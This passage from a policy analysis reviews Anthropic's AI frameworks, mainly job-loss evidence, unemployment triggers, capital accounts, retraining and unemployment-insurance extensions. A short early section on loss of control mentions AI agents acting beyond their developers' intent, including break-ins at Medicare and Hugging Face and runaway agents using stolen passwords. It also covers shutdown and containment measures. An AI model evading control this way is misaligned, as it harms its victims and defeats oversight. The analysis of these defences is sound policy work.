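They also suggest that the basic measures should come before the huge expansion of disclosure capacity. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. A forgotten key that once went unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. The FBI describes attackers combining several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system. Many such mistakes are local, so they never enter the disclosure process and no vendor will issue a patch for them. Taking a utility's forgotten login page off the internet would do more against these attacks than handling reports faster.

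That could change. The NCSC said the current programs are noisy and easy to detect, so its sample may miss quieter attackers who use new flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November the NCSC had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the surge in discovered flaws. Disclosure capacity takes time to build, and a government that waited for exploitation to rise before building it would repeat the mistake Anthropic warns about. But if money is short, the evidence is stronger for helping small operators.

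The FBI goes further than the framework in one respect, by recommending that systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, because automated attacks move faster than people can respond. Anthropic asks government only to distribute best practices on using AI to detect and repair breaches within minutes or hours. Advice alone won't help a school district with no security staff. The NCSC's David Chismon has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, so the simpler automatic responses are a better place to begin.

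### No comparable plan for loss of control

Anthropic covers society's defences against loss of control and automated research in one paragraph. It admits that this work is "less mature" than the plans for biology and cyber. It suggests developing ways to detect AI systems acting outside their developers' control, and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down, but makes no detailed recommendations.

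Mowshowitz considers these the largest risks from AI and calls the omission "very disappointing". At a minimum, he wants governments to look for such systems and respond when they find them, even before anyone has worked out the best response. He thinks they should stop the system by default if nobody can think of anything better.

His criticism is stronger after the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, when outsiders had to deal with AI systems acting beyond what their developer intended. Some of the cyber measures would help in such cases, since automatic isolation works the same way whether a criminal or a runaway agent is using a stolen password. But a victim also needs to know which company to call, and someone needs the authority to cut off the agent's computing power. Even before the harder scientific problems are solved, Congress could require developers and large cloud providers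 to keep an emergency contact available at all hours and to practice shutdowns with government.

Automated AI research is harder to defend against from outside the company doing it. A hospital can prepare for a virus or a cyberattack, but it can do little about an AI system helping to design a more dangerous successor inside a developer's data center. Most of the protection would have to come from rules on developers, including rules on the models they use only internally.

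## Measuring job loss and deciding when to act

The Economic Policy Framework addresses the possibility that AI will take over work that companies now pay people to do. Many workers could lose their jobs, and others might never find a first one, even if every AI model did exactly what its developer intended. Anthropic doesn't try to predict how many people this would affect. It wants each of the framework's three tiers of measures to give governments enough time to judge whether they need the next.

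Economists disagree so widely about AI's economic effects that basing a plan on one forecast would be risky. Anthropic cites two papers from 2024 to show the range. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* predicts modest growth from higher productivity, while *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, includes cases in which output doubles but wages collapse. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how many tasks AI can take over. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Acemoglu has since joined nearly 200 economists and technology leaders in signing a letter that warns of AI's economic risks and also notes its opportunities, which suggests that someone can expect modest effects and still want governments to prepare for large ones.

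### Temporary and lasting job loss

Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labor market recovers, from an "enduring restructuring", in which demand for human work stays much lower. Workers need support until jobs return after a temporary shock, but an enduring restructuring calls for permanent changes in how people get an income.

A remedy for temporary job loss can do harm if the loss is permanent. Suppose an insurance company no longer needs 100 of its claims processors, and the government pays it to keep them for two years. If demand for their work recovers, the company still has experienced staff and the workers have avoided a long job search. If demand never recovers, the government has paid for jobs with no future, and the workers have spent two years getting no closer to a new occupation. More broadly, Anthropic worries that such measures strengthen the link between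 having a job and having an income, which society may need to loosen if there is too little work.

The framework says it will flag the measures that carry this risk, but it doesn't clearly label any. It also offers no test for telling the two kinds of job loss apart, and they would look much the same for the first few months. One useful sign would be the share of unemployed people who have been out of work for at least 27 weeks. In October 2026 that share was 27.6%, or 2.0 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If it kept rising while the economy grew, a lasting change would be more likely, but new job losses take six months to show up in this measure.

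### Statistics, analysts and benefit systems

Anthropic wants three things in place whatever happens. The first is better measurement, meaning more money for statistical agencies, regular surveys about AI, and mandatory reports from AI developers and other firms on how they use AI and how it affects their workforce.

The official unemployment figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. That is enough to estimate a national rate, but total employment has to change by about 650,000 in a month before the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers the change statistically significant. The survey can't reliably track a group as small as young accountants. A government shutdown stopped the survey in October 2025, so there are no figures for that month.

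Anthropic contributes data through the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts a sample of Claude conversations by the work tasks they resemble. Since June, Anthropic (2026) has drawn on conversations from every day instead of a single week, and has linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. The data cover only how people use one company's product. About 30% of the survey's respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and Anthropic acknowledges that the sample is not representative.

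In October the company also reported on its own staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Junior roles made up a shrinking share of its technical hiring. By August, the AI agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour worked by a person. The figures are valuable, but Anthropic chose what to measure and publish. A legal duty to report would be most useful if every large firm had to provide the same data, such as hires, departures and hours by age and occupation. The framework doesn't specify who would have to report, how often, or whether the public would see the results. It is much vaguer on these points than the Advanced AI Framework is about risk reports.

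The second foundation is a small government unit that would track AI in each sector of the economy, test whether institutions could cope with a shock, and flag early signs that action is needed. Anthropic compares it to the Council of Economic Advisers, which the US created for the transition after the Second World War. Anthropic does not specify whether anyone would have to act on the unit's warnings.

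The third investment is in the systems that pay benefits. Many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not keep up with claims during the pandemic. These states took months to carry out emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Anthropic wants systems that can process claims faster, adjust when Congress changes the benefits, and check identities across state lines. This is the safest of the three investments because it would also be useful in an ordinary recession.

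### Whether AI is already costing jobs

The framework starts from evidence that young workers in occupations exposed to AI are falling behind. The main study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), has since grown stronger in some respects. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

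Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before, so the gap opened because firms hired fewer of them into those jobs.

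The case for blaming AI is weaker than the headline number makes it look. In a comparison of only the most and least exposed fifths of jobs, young workers in the most exposed fifth were about 18 percentage points behind. After adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the gap was about 9 points and only marginally significant. Education might explain the difference instead of AI, or AI might have more effect on jobs held by college-educated workers, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

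Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory studied unemployment for Anthropic in March 2026. They measured workers' exposure to AI partly by what people actually use Claude for, giving more weight to tasks it does alone than to tasks it helps with. They used the government's household survey to compare unemployment rates among the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no measured exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could have detected a change of roughly one percentage point, so a smaller effect may have gone unnoticed.

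They did find that people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this was "just barely" significant. According to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), McCrory updated the unemployment result in August, reached the same conclusion, and expected it to hold for 12 months. He also pointed out that hiring had slowed across the economy since 2022, which hurts people looking for a first job whether or not AI is involved.

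Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed jobs after 2023, and low earners fared worst. Brynjolfsson's team instead found a change in employment but not in base pay. They also cite a California study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates, but their own data do not show such an increase.

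The spending-management company Ramp and the data provider Revelio Labs found a more encouraging result. According to Windfall Trust, firms that used AI heavily increased their headcount by 10% to 12% compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly, and early-career jobs also grew. Two Harvard researchers replied that growing firms may spend more on everything, including AI. Even if AI caused the growth, those firms may have taken business and jobs from their competitors.

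Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) is right that there is no consensus yet. The best-supported conclusion is that young people now find it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI, and that AI is probably part of the reason. None of these studies found mass job loss.

### What 5% and 10% mean in people

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its "primary trigger" because it is widely understood, regularly measured and a direct sign of the labor market's health. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that the rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% in October. The labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, was about 170.5 million. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the official data, puts the number of unemployed at 6.9 million.

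| Unemployment rate | People unemployed, with today's labor force | Increase from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Tier 1) | 8.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 10% (Tier 2) | 17.1 million | 10.2 million |
| 14.8% (peak of April 2020) | 25.2 million | 18.3 million |
| About 25% (peak of 1933) | 42.6 million | 35.7 million |

Either of the last two rows could mark the start of Tier 3, because Anthropic doesn't specify which historical peak it means. The two differ by more than 17 million people. Anthropic's description of Tier 3 refers to levels "never before sustained", so the brief spike of 2020 may not count. Massenkoff and McCrory calculated that laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs would raise unemployment from 4% to 13%, which is below both peaks.

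Tier 1 hardly needs a trigger, because Anthropic describes it as a baseline economy in which the headline numbers look normal, and wants some of the measures to start before any disruption is visible. The rate therefore matters mainly for deciding when to move to Tiers 2 and 3.

### How the rate can miss job loss

To count as unemployed, a person must have no job, be available for work and have looked for work in the past four weeks. Someone who gives up looking leaves the labor force and is no longer counted as unemployed. Someone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed, even a laid-off programmer who delivered food for a few hours.

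Suppose AI eliminates the jobs of three million people. In one case, they all keep looking for work. In another, 1.2 million stop looking, 1.5 million take worse jobs and only 300,000 keep looking.

| | November 2026 | All keep looking | Most give up or take worse jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 6.9 million | 9.9 million | 7.2 million |
| Labor force | 170.5 million | 170.5 million | 169.3 million |
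| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Share of adults in the labor force | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.4% |

The same three million people lose their jobs in both versions, but in the second, unemployment rises only to 4.3%, a level it had already reached earlier in 2026.

The unemployment rate can also stay low when displaced workers do find new jobs. According to Windfall Trust, Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace more than 9% of the US workforce over a ten-year transition. That is about 15 million people, or 1.5 million a year. If the losses came evenly and each person needed six months to find another job, about 770,000 would be out of work at any one time. They would add less than half a percentage point to the rate, so it could stay below 5% throughout.

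November's figures show a mild version of the first problem. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell because the labor force shrank by 178,000. One month of data proves little, since a change of that size is well within the survey's margin of error, and AI may have had nothing to do with it. Dean Baker, an economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said that with almost no net immigration, average growth of 47,000 jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

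Unemployment figures are most likely to miss young people. Massenkoff and McCrory warn that a graduate who can't find a first job may stay at university or stop looking. The trigger could therefore miss the group whose difficulties Anthropic cites as its first evidence. Windfall Trust suggests that hiring and labor force participation might be better measures, and calls unemployment a "lagged lower bound" on the number of people affected.

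Congress still has good reason to keep using the unemployment rate as a measure. Being unemployed means wanting a job and not having one, which is clearly a harm, whereas people may leave the labor force to retire, study or raise children. A drop in hiring for one occupation may matter little if another is growing. High unemployment should be enough to trigger a response, but Congress shouldn't require it before acting.

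### Other signals and the space between tiers

Anthropic partly accepts this, and also tells governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income. But it gives no threshold for any of them and doesn't explain what should happen if they worsen while unemployment stays low, so an official who wanted to wait could point to the 4% unemployment rate.

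Some of the numbers for a broader trigger already exist. In October, 4.8 million people were working part-time because they couldn't get full-time work, and another 1.6 million wanted a job and had looked within the past year but not the past month. Adding both groups to the unemployed gives a rate of about 7.9%. A law could require a response if that broader rate rose by two points within a year, regardless of the headline rate. For young workers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by experience and exposure to AI. The government could pay for a similar dashboard, though it would need a lasting agreement with ADP or its own access to payroll records.

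The framework also doesn't cover unemployment rates between the tiers. At 7.5% unemployment, nearly 13 million people would be out of work, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they should get Tier 1 measures, Tier 2 measures or something in between. It doesn't specify how long the rate must stay near 10%, whether a state with high unemployment could qualify before the whole country does, or when support should end. Measures that increased with each percentage point of unemployment would avoid most of these questions.

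A harder problem is that the unemployment rate doesn't show why people are out of work. It rose from 5% to 10% in the Great Recession for reasons unrelated to AI, and a similar downturn would meet Anthropic's threshold for Tier 2. Longer unemployment benefits would make sense whatever the cause, but rules to slow the replacement of workers by AI would make little sense if a banking crisis had caused the layoffs. Congress could make the general measures automatic and let the new government unit advise on those aimed at AI. The unit would need time, because researchers with several years of payroll records still can't determine how much of the gap among young workers AI has caused.

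## Near 5% unemployment: capital accounts and help with changing jobs

In Tier 1, unemployment looks normal, but AI is eroding the value of people's skills faster than they can learn new ones. Anthropic's main proposal for this tier is to give every American a capital account. Anthropic also proposes five smaller measures that would either help workers change jobs or persuade employers to keep them.

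### The accounts that already exist

The federal government already runs accounts of this kind for children. A July 2025 law created Trump Accounts, a type of retirement account that a parent or guardian manages until the child turns 18. Any American child with a Social Security number is eligible, and the government puts in $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 to 2028, according to the official investor guide *Trump Accounts*. The Treasury finished enrolling eligible children automatically on October 1, 2026, but a parent still has to claim each account. The nearly 70 million accounts have received more than $9 billion so far (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*), an average of about $130 each.

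Money in a Trump Account normally goes into funds that track a broad index of American shares, such as the S&P 500. The law rules out funds for a single industry and caps annual fees at 0.1%, according to the IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026). After the child turns 18, the account works much like any other retirement account. The owner pays a 10% penalty on withdrawals before age 59½, with exceptions for purposes such as education, according to GOBankingRates' *Trump Accounts Arrive July 4*.

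### The changes Anthropic wants

The oldest children who receive the government's $1,000 will turn 18 in 2043, so the current accounts cannot help people who lose their jobs this decade. Anthropic would make the accounts permanent and extend them to young adults entering the workforce, to people already working in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults.

The framework doesn't say how much money each account would start with. At $1,000 each, accounts for the 170.5 million people in the labor force would cost about $170 billion. Starting with occupations exposed to AI would be cheaper, but researchers measure exposure in different ways, and Congress would have to pick one measure. A translator who lost her job a month before the law passed might get nothing, because the proposal refers to "incumbent workers".

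Anthropic would also let people withdraw money for retraining, relocation, credentials and other costs of changing jobs. Under current rules, a 30-year-old who withdrew $2,850 to move to another city for work would owe a $285 penalty on top of income tax. Removing the penalty is reasonable, but early withdrawals give up the growth that makes the accounts worth having. The people AI displaces first would use up their savings before others did, and would own the least if the economy later boomed.

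The most unusual change would put shares in AI companies into the accounts. Anthropic objects in its companion summary that the accounts can hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies". A fund that tracks the S&P 500 does include a stake in some AI companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, but in June an index fund could not have held Anthropic or OpenAI, which had not yet sold shares to the public.

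On July 2, three weeks after Anthropic published its framework, the Treasury made part of this possible by announcing that it would accept large gifts of listed shares for the accounts (US Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026)). In November, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, pledged one new share to every active account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match it. The two shares were worth about $255 at that week's price. SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December, and Musk's are due in June 2027.

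SpaceX's half shows that even a large gift of equity gives each person little. Lin calculates that issuing about 70 million new shares would dilute the existing owners by about 0.5% and give each child $127. To give every child $1,000, SpaceX would have to put nearly eight shares in each account, or about 4% of the company in total.

Anthropic's contribution is still unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that one of the company's seven co-founders would make a large gift to the accounts within weeks, but EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) found no details of the donor, the amount or the form. Such a gift would be generous but would not commit the company to anything. Windfall Trust had suggested that sharing equity with the public at a stock market launch would show whether the framework was a credible commitment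 or "cheap talk".

### What $1,000 would grow into

Suppose the government puts $1,000 into an account that earns 6% a year. The last column compares the balance with a salary of $50,000 a year.

| Years | Balance | Weeks of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,338 | 1.4 |
| 10 | $1,791 | 1.9 |
| 18 | $2,854 | 3.0 |
| 40 | $10,286 | 10.7 |

After five years, the account would replace less than a week and a half of pay, and even less after inflation. For each account to reach half a year's pay in five years, the government would have to start it with about $18,700, which would cost more than $3 trillion for the whole labor force.

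Anthropic admits the measure "does not cushion near-term displacement". It puts the accounts in Tier 1 anyway because they need years to grow, and a government that waited for mass unemployment would start them too late. It also says the accounts must be combined with the income support in the later tiers.

### Whether taxes would do the job better

A simpler plan would be to tax the gains from AI when they arrive and give the money to people who need it. At 5% unemployment, one in twenty members of the labor force is out of work, so the same $170 billion that would give everyone in the labor force $1,000 could give each unemployed person $20,000. Taxes also don't require anyone to guess which companies will do well.

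The argument for accounts is that people who own shares before AI raises their value benefit automatically. If the shares triple, $1,000 invested beforehand becomes $3,000, while a government that waits has to pay $3,000 for the same shares. A government could still tax the gains afterwards, so the stronger argument is political. A future Congress might refuse to raise the tax, especially if AI had made a few companies and their owners very powerful. It would be much harder for Congress to take away accounts that 170 million people already own.

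That is a decent reason to start early with small sums, but not to fund the accounts with money the government needs for unemployment insurance. The much larger accounts Anthropic discusses for Tier 3 would make that choice more expensive.

### The risk of holding AI shares

AI shares could give workers a kind of insurance, because they might rise in value just when AI takes people's jobs. But an account that had grown to $1,338 and then tripled would still hold only about four weeks of pay. The insurance could also fail if AI replaced workers while competition kept the developers' profits low, or if the profits went to companies that the accounts don't hold. And if investors decided that they had overpaid for AI, the shares and the job market could fall together.

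SpaceX is already a small example of how donated shares can lose value. Its shares closed at $146.03 on October 16, according to *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026), and at $127.44 on November 25, a fall of 13% in less than six weeks. Families can't refuse donated shares and generally can't sell them for five years, or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17 if that comes sooner, even if the company's finances worsen. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that families have no choice in either matter. According to the regulations, donors hope that a five-year holding period will make families feel they have a stake in the company. That benefits the donor, and it is an odd use of a child's savings.

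Anthropic is itself an AI company proposing that the public should own AI companies. If the accounts bought AI shares, the purchases would push up the price. Companies could avoid that problem by giving the shares away, but tens of millions of small shareholders might still oppose safety rules that threatened their savings. Congress could reduce both problems by putting any AI shares into a broad fund, limiting them to a small part of each account, and letting people sell. Anthropic's proposal includes none of these measures.

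### Wage insurance

The five smaller tools would reach people sooner. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. The United States has tried it within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. A machinist whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second before reaching the limit.

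Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used the age limit as a natural experiment in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Workers slightly too young for the payments should otherwise be much like those just old enough, so a difference between the two groups is probably due to the insurance. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. According to Anthropic, the extra income tax and the savings on unemployment benefits covered the cost of the insurance.

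Results from other countries are weaker. In the 1990s, Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Researchers chose at random who got the offer, which is an even better test than an age limit, and the offer had only a small effect on employment. Few people used a similar German scheme for older workers, and its evaluators saw no clear effect on whether people found jobs.

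The American result on wage insurance is encouraging, but it comes from workers of about 50 whose jobs had gone abroad. The clearest sign of harm from AI so far is among people aged 22 to 25, and a graduate who can't find a first job has no earlier wage to insure. Payments that end after two years don't help much if AI has permanently lowered the value of someone's skills. Congress could reasonably offer wage insurance to workers of all ages in a few states and measure the results before paying for it everywhere.

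### Occupational licenses

About 24% of American workers hold a license or certification, and someone who moves to another state may have to qualify again. Anthropic wants the federal government to fund states that recognize each other's licenses or shorten the licensing process. States would keep their rules on what license holders may do and who supervises them.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in US States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas studied occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raises wages but reduces the number of people who do the work. Consumers value licensed workers somewhat more, but not enough to make up for the higher prices and the time workers spend qualifying. Kleiner and Soltas estimated the net loss at 12% of the total benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation.

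Anthropic's reform would recover only part of that loss, because it makes licenses easier to get without abolishing any. The estimate also comes from occupations that only some states license, so it may not hold for surgeons, whom every state licenses. Existing license holders would probably earn a little less as newcomers arrived, which is why they tend to resist such reforms. Even so, this is one of the better ideas on the list, because it would cost the government little and would be worth doing even if AI never displaced anyone.

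### Tax credits for keeping workers

Anthropic also suggests multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move the affected workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. The difficulty is that the credits can also pay companies for what they would have done anyway. Suppose an insurer moves 200 claims processors into new roles and receives $5,000 for each, or $1 million in all. If it would have kept 150 of them without the credit, the government has saved 50 jobs at a cost of $20,000 each.

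The best evidence Anthropic cites comes from Italy, where the government paid part of workers' lost wages when struggling firms cut hours. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais's *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023) compares firms that were eligible for the scheme, based on their size and industry, with firms that weren't. Firms that used the scheme cut hours sharply but kept many more of their workers. It also kept people in unproductive firms, which slowed their move to better ones. This is only indirect evidence for Anthropic's credit, because the Italian scheme paid people to work less in the same job until business recovered, while the credit would pay firms to give workers different work.

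Fraud is another danger. The Employee Retention Credit, which Congress created during the pandemic, attracted so many improper claims that the IRS stopped processing new claims in September 2023. A credit for "substantially different roles" would be even harder to check, because a company can change a job title without changing the job.

If AI mainly reduces hiring, the credits would also help people who already have jobs rather than those struggling to find one. Windfall Trust describes them as a way of "defending incumbents". A firm that keeps 200 claims processors because of a tax credit has less reason to recruit 20 graduates. If Congress wants to subsidize employment at all in Tier 1, a credit for hiring people into their first jobs would fit the evidence better.

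### Training grants

Retraining is the most popular answer to job loss from AI, but Anthropic concedes that the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed. It would fund "sectoral" programs, which train people for jobs that employers in a particular industry are trying to fill.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, a 2020 working paper by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, is Anthropic's main evidence. They examined randomized trials of programs that screened low-wage applicants, taught them job skills and helped with problems outside work. Earnings rose by 14% to 39%. Most of the gain came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, not simply from getting more of them into work. Katz and colleagues think employers provide too little training in transferable skills, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards, and that the programs partly fill this gap.

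In August 2026, Anthropic published a much broader review by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and its own economist Maxim Massenkoff. They combined 56 randomized American studies of job training and also looked at European experiments. According to Anthropic, offering someone a place raised their chance of having a job by an average of two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government recovered more than half of its money through taxes and lower benefits, and the programs roughly broke even for society as a whole. Work Shift, an education newsletter, gives slightly lower averages from the full review, of about two points and $800.

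Gains of that size would barely lower unemployment in a crisis. If unemployment rose from 4% to 5%, about 1.7 million more people would be looking for work. Training all of them would cost about $22 billion and, at the average effect, put an extra 34,000 to 51,000 of them into jobs. That would lower the unemployment rate by 0.03 percentage points at most. Some of those people would also take jobs that would otherwise have gone to others.

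A few sectoral programs did far better in the review, notably Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas. The best raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. They screened applicants intensively, let employers help decide what to teach, and followed local demand. But attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because a new program can need years to build relationships with employers. The results also come from applicants screened for their likelihood of success, so a program that took everyone might achieve much less.

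These programs also don't suit everyone whom AI may displace. The trials mostly covered young or low-income jobseekers training for jobs such as nursing aide, welder or IT support technician. A displaced 45-year-old accountant might need years of study to earn as much again. AI may also displace workers in some of the jobs these programs train people for, since a language model can do a good part of IT support.

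Records of ordinary federal training raise a similar doubt. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Google DeepMind, 2026) analyzed more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023. Participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. The paper measured exposure by how routine a job's tasks are, which is a poor guide to what language models can do, so the result may not carry over to AI. Training can also still help people who stay exposed. A study described in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job* (2025) found benefits for displaced workers even in occupations at risk of automation.

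Roodman and Massenkoff write, in a passage quoted by Work Shift, that "it seems doubtful that we currently have programs capable of meeting the moment". They recommend that governments and other funders invest now in demonstrating, testing and expanding the most promising programs. One idea is to expand a leading program rapidly for a specific group of workers and measure the results carefully.

This supports the framework's choice of sectoral programs over general retraining, but it doesn't show that they are ready for wide use. The framework cites "significant income gains" but leaves out the failed attempts to replicate these programs. Congress should therefore treat the first grants as experiments and choose participants at random when suitable applicants outnumber places. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the review, since an AI company has an obvious interest in people believing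 that displaced workers can easily retrain.

### Job matching

The last tool is better information. Anthropic wants public investment in AI systems that match people to jobs by their skills, and in digital records that let workers prove what they have learned or done. For example, a warehouse supervisor might not think of applying to run a hospital's supply room, but software could show that the two jobs need similar skills.

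Researchers have tested simpler versions of this. In a British experiment by Michèle Belot and colleagues, jobseekers searched for real vacancies in weekly sessions, and half of them also saw suggestions for related occupations. The suggestions led people to consider a wider range of jobs and get more interviews, especially if they had been searching narrowly. Later studies, including a Swedish one with 59 million personalized recommendations, covered far more people. Anthropic describes the effect of such recommendations on reemployment as modest.

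A recommendation costs almost nothing to send, so even a modest effect can be worthwhile. But matching only helps if the jobs exist. If 100 people are competing for 80 openings, better software can fill the openings sooner and with better-suited people, but 20 people will still be without work. In a paper that Work Shift describes, Rachel Lipson, a former adviser to the Biden administration, says policymakers must ask whether young workers are held back by a lack of skills, poor matching, too few entry-level jobs, or the fact that they cost more than they produce at first. Training and matching address the first two, and Lipson warns that training alone cannot make up for a fall in entry-level hiring.

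## Near 10% unemployment: longer benefits and slower displacement

In Tier 2, at about 10% unemployment, Anthropic mainly proposes paying unemployment benefits for longer. It would add help for workers in the hardest-hit industries and a monthly payment for people unemployment insurance doesn't cover. The company would also support government rules that make firms replace people more slowly, though this appears in the framework's introduction and not in its list of Tier 2 measures.

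### Who gets unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of a worker's pay after a job loss that wasn't the worker's fault. Employers fund it through payroll taxes, and each state sets its own benefit amounts and durations under broad federal rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* explains that most states replace half of previous wages, up to a weekly maximum, for up to 26 weeks. The average payment was about $475 a week in the year to February 2026.

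The maximum weekly unemployment benefit ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,051 in Massachusetts in July 2025. The low maximums matter because many jobs exposed to AI pay well. A programmer who earned $100,000 a year, or $1,923 a week, would get about half of that in Massachusetts but 12% in Mississippi. States also differ in how long benefits last. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop paying after 12 weeks, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

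Extending unemployment benefits mostly helps people who qualified in the first place, and many unemployed people receive none. In 2018 only 28% of unemployed people received regular state benefits, according to Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese's *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*. Applicants need enough earnings over a 12-month period, which excludes many new graduates, and the system generally doesn't cover the self-employed. Other people qualify but never apply.

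### How a rate stuck at 10% turns the extension off

Extended Benefits, a program Congress created in 1970, adds up to 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. The federal government and the state each pay half. Either the insured unemployment rate or the total unemployment rate can trigger the extra weeks. The insured rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of the jobs covered by unemployment insurance. The total rate is the commonly reported figure from the household survey.

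| Measure | Adopted by states | Level needed | Rise needed | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | Compulsory | 5% | 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years | 13 |
| Insured rate | Optional | 6% | None | 13 |
| Total rate | Optional | 6.5% | 110% of the rate for the same period in either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Total rate | Optional | 8% | Same as for 6.5% | 20 |

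The required rise, known as a look-back, limits the program to states where unemployment has recently gone up. Suppose a state has adopted the optional total-rate triggers, and its unemployment rate is 4% throughout 2027, then jumps to 10% in January 2028 and stays there.

| Middle of | Unemployment rate | Lowest rate in the previous two years | Rate needed to pass the look-back | Extended Benefits |
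|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 4% | 4.4% | 20 weeks |
| 2029 | 10% | 4% | 4.4% | 20 weeks |
| 2030 | 10% | 10% | 11% | None |

By the middle of 2030, unemployment has not improved, but the program has switched off because 10% has become the normal rate. Payments stop at once, even for someone in the third week of an extension. At the average benefit, a person who would have received all 20 weeks loses $9,500.

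A slow rise in unemployment can fail the same test. If a state's rate rose from 6% to 6.5% over two years, it would reach the 6.5% level but miss the look-back, which would require 6.6%. AI could plausibly displace people that gradually.

The optional 6% trigger has no look-back, but it is hard to reach because so few unemployed people claim regular benefits. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* explains that the insured rate also leaves out people who have moved on to an extension. The rate can therefore fall while the total number of people on benefits stays the same.

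States have had little reason to adopt the optional total-rate triggers because they pay half the cost of the extra benefits. No more than 11 states had adopted them at any time up to 2019, except when emergency laws made the federal government pay the full cost. The basic extension lasts for 13 weeks or half the state's regular maximum, whichever is less, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, so a state with 12 weeks of regular benefits adds only six.

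### What an automatic trigger would change

Anthropic suggests making the benefit extension automatic and uniform across states. It doesn't specify what unemployment rate would trigger the extension, how many weeks it would add, or when it would end. "Uniform" could mean that every state applies the same formula to its own unemployment rate, or that all states extend benefits at the same time.

A bill introduced in July 2025 by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, shows one way to do both. Under the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), benefits would last longer at four levels of unemployment, with no look-back and with the federal government paying the full cost:

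- 13 extra weeks at 5.5%
- 26 at 6.5%
- 39 at 7.5%
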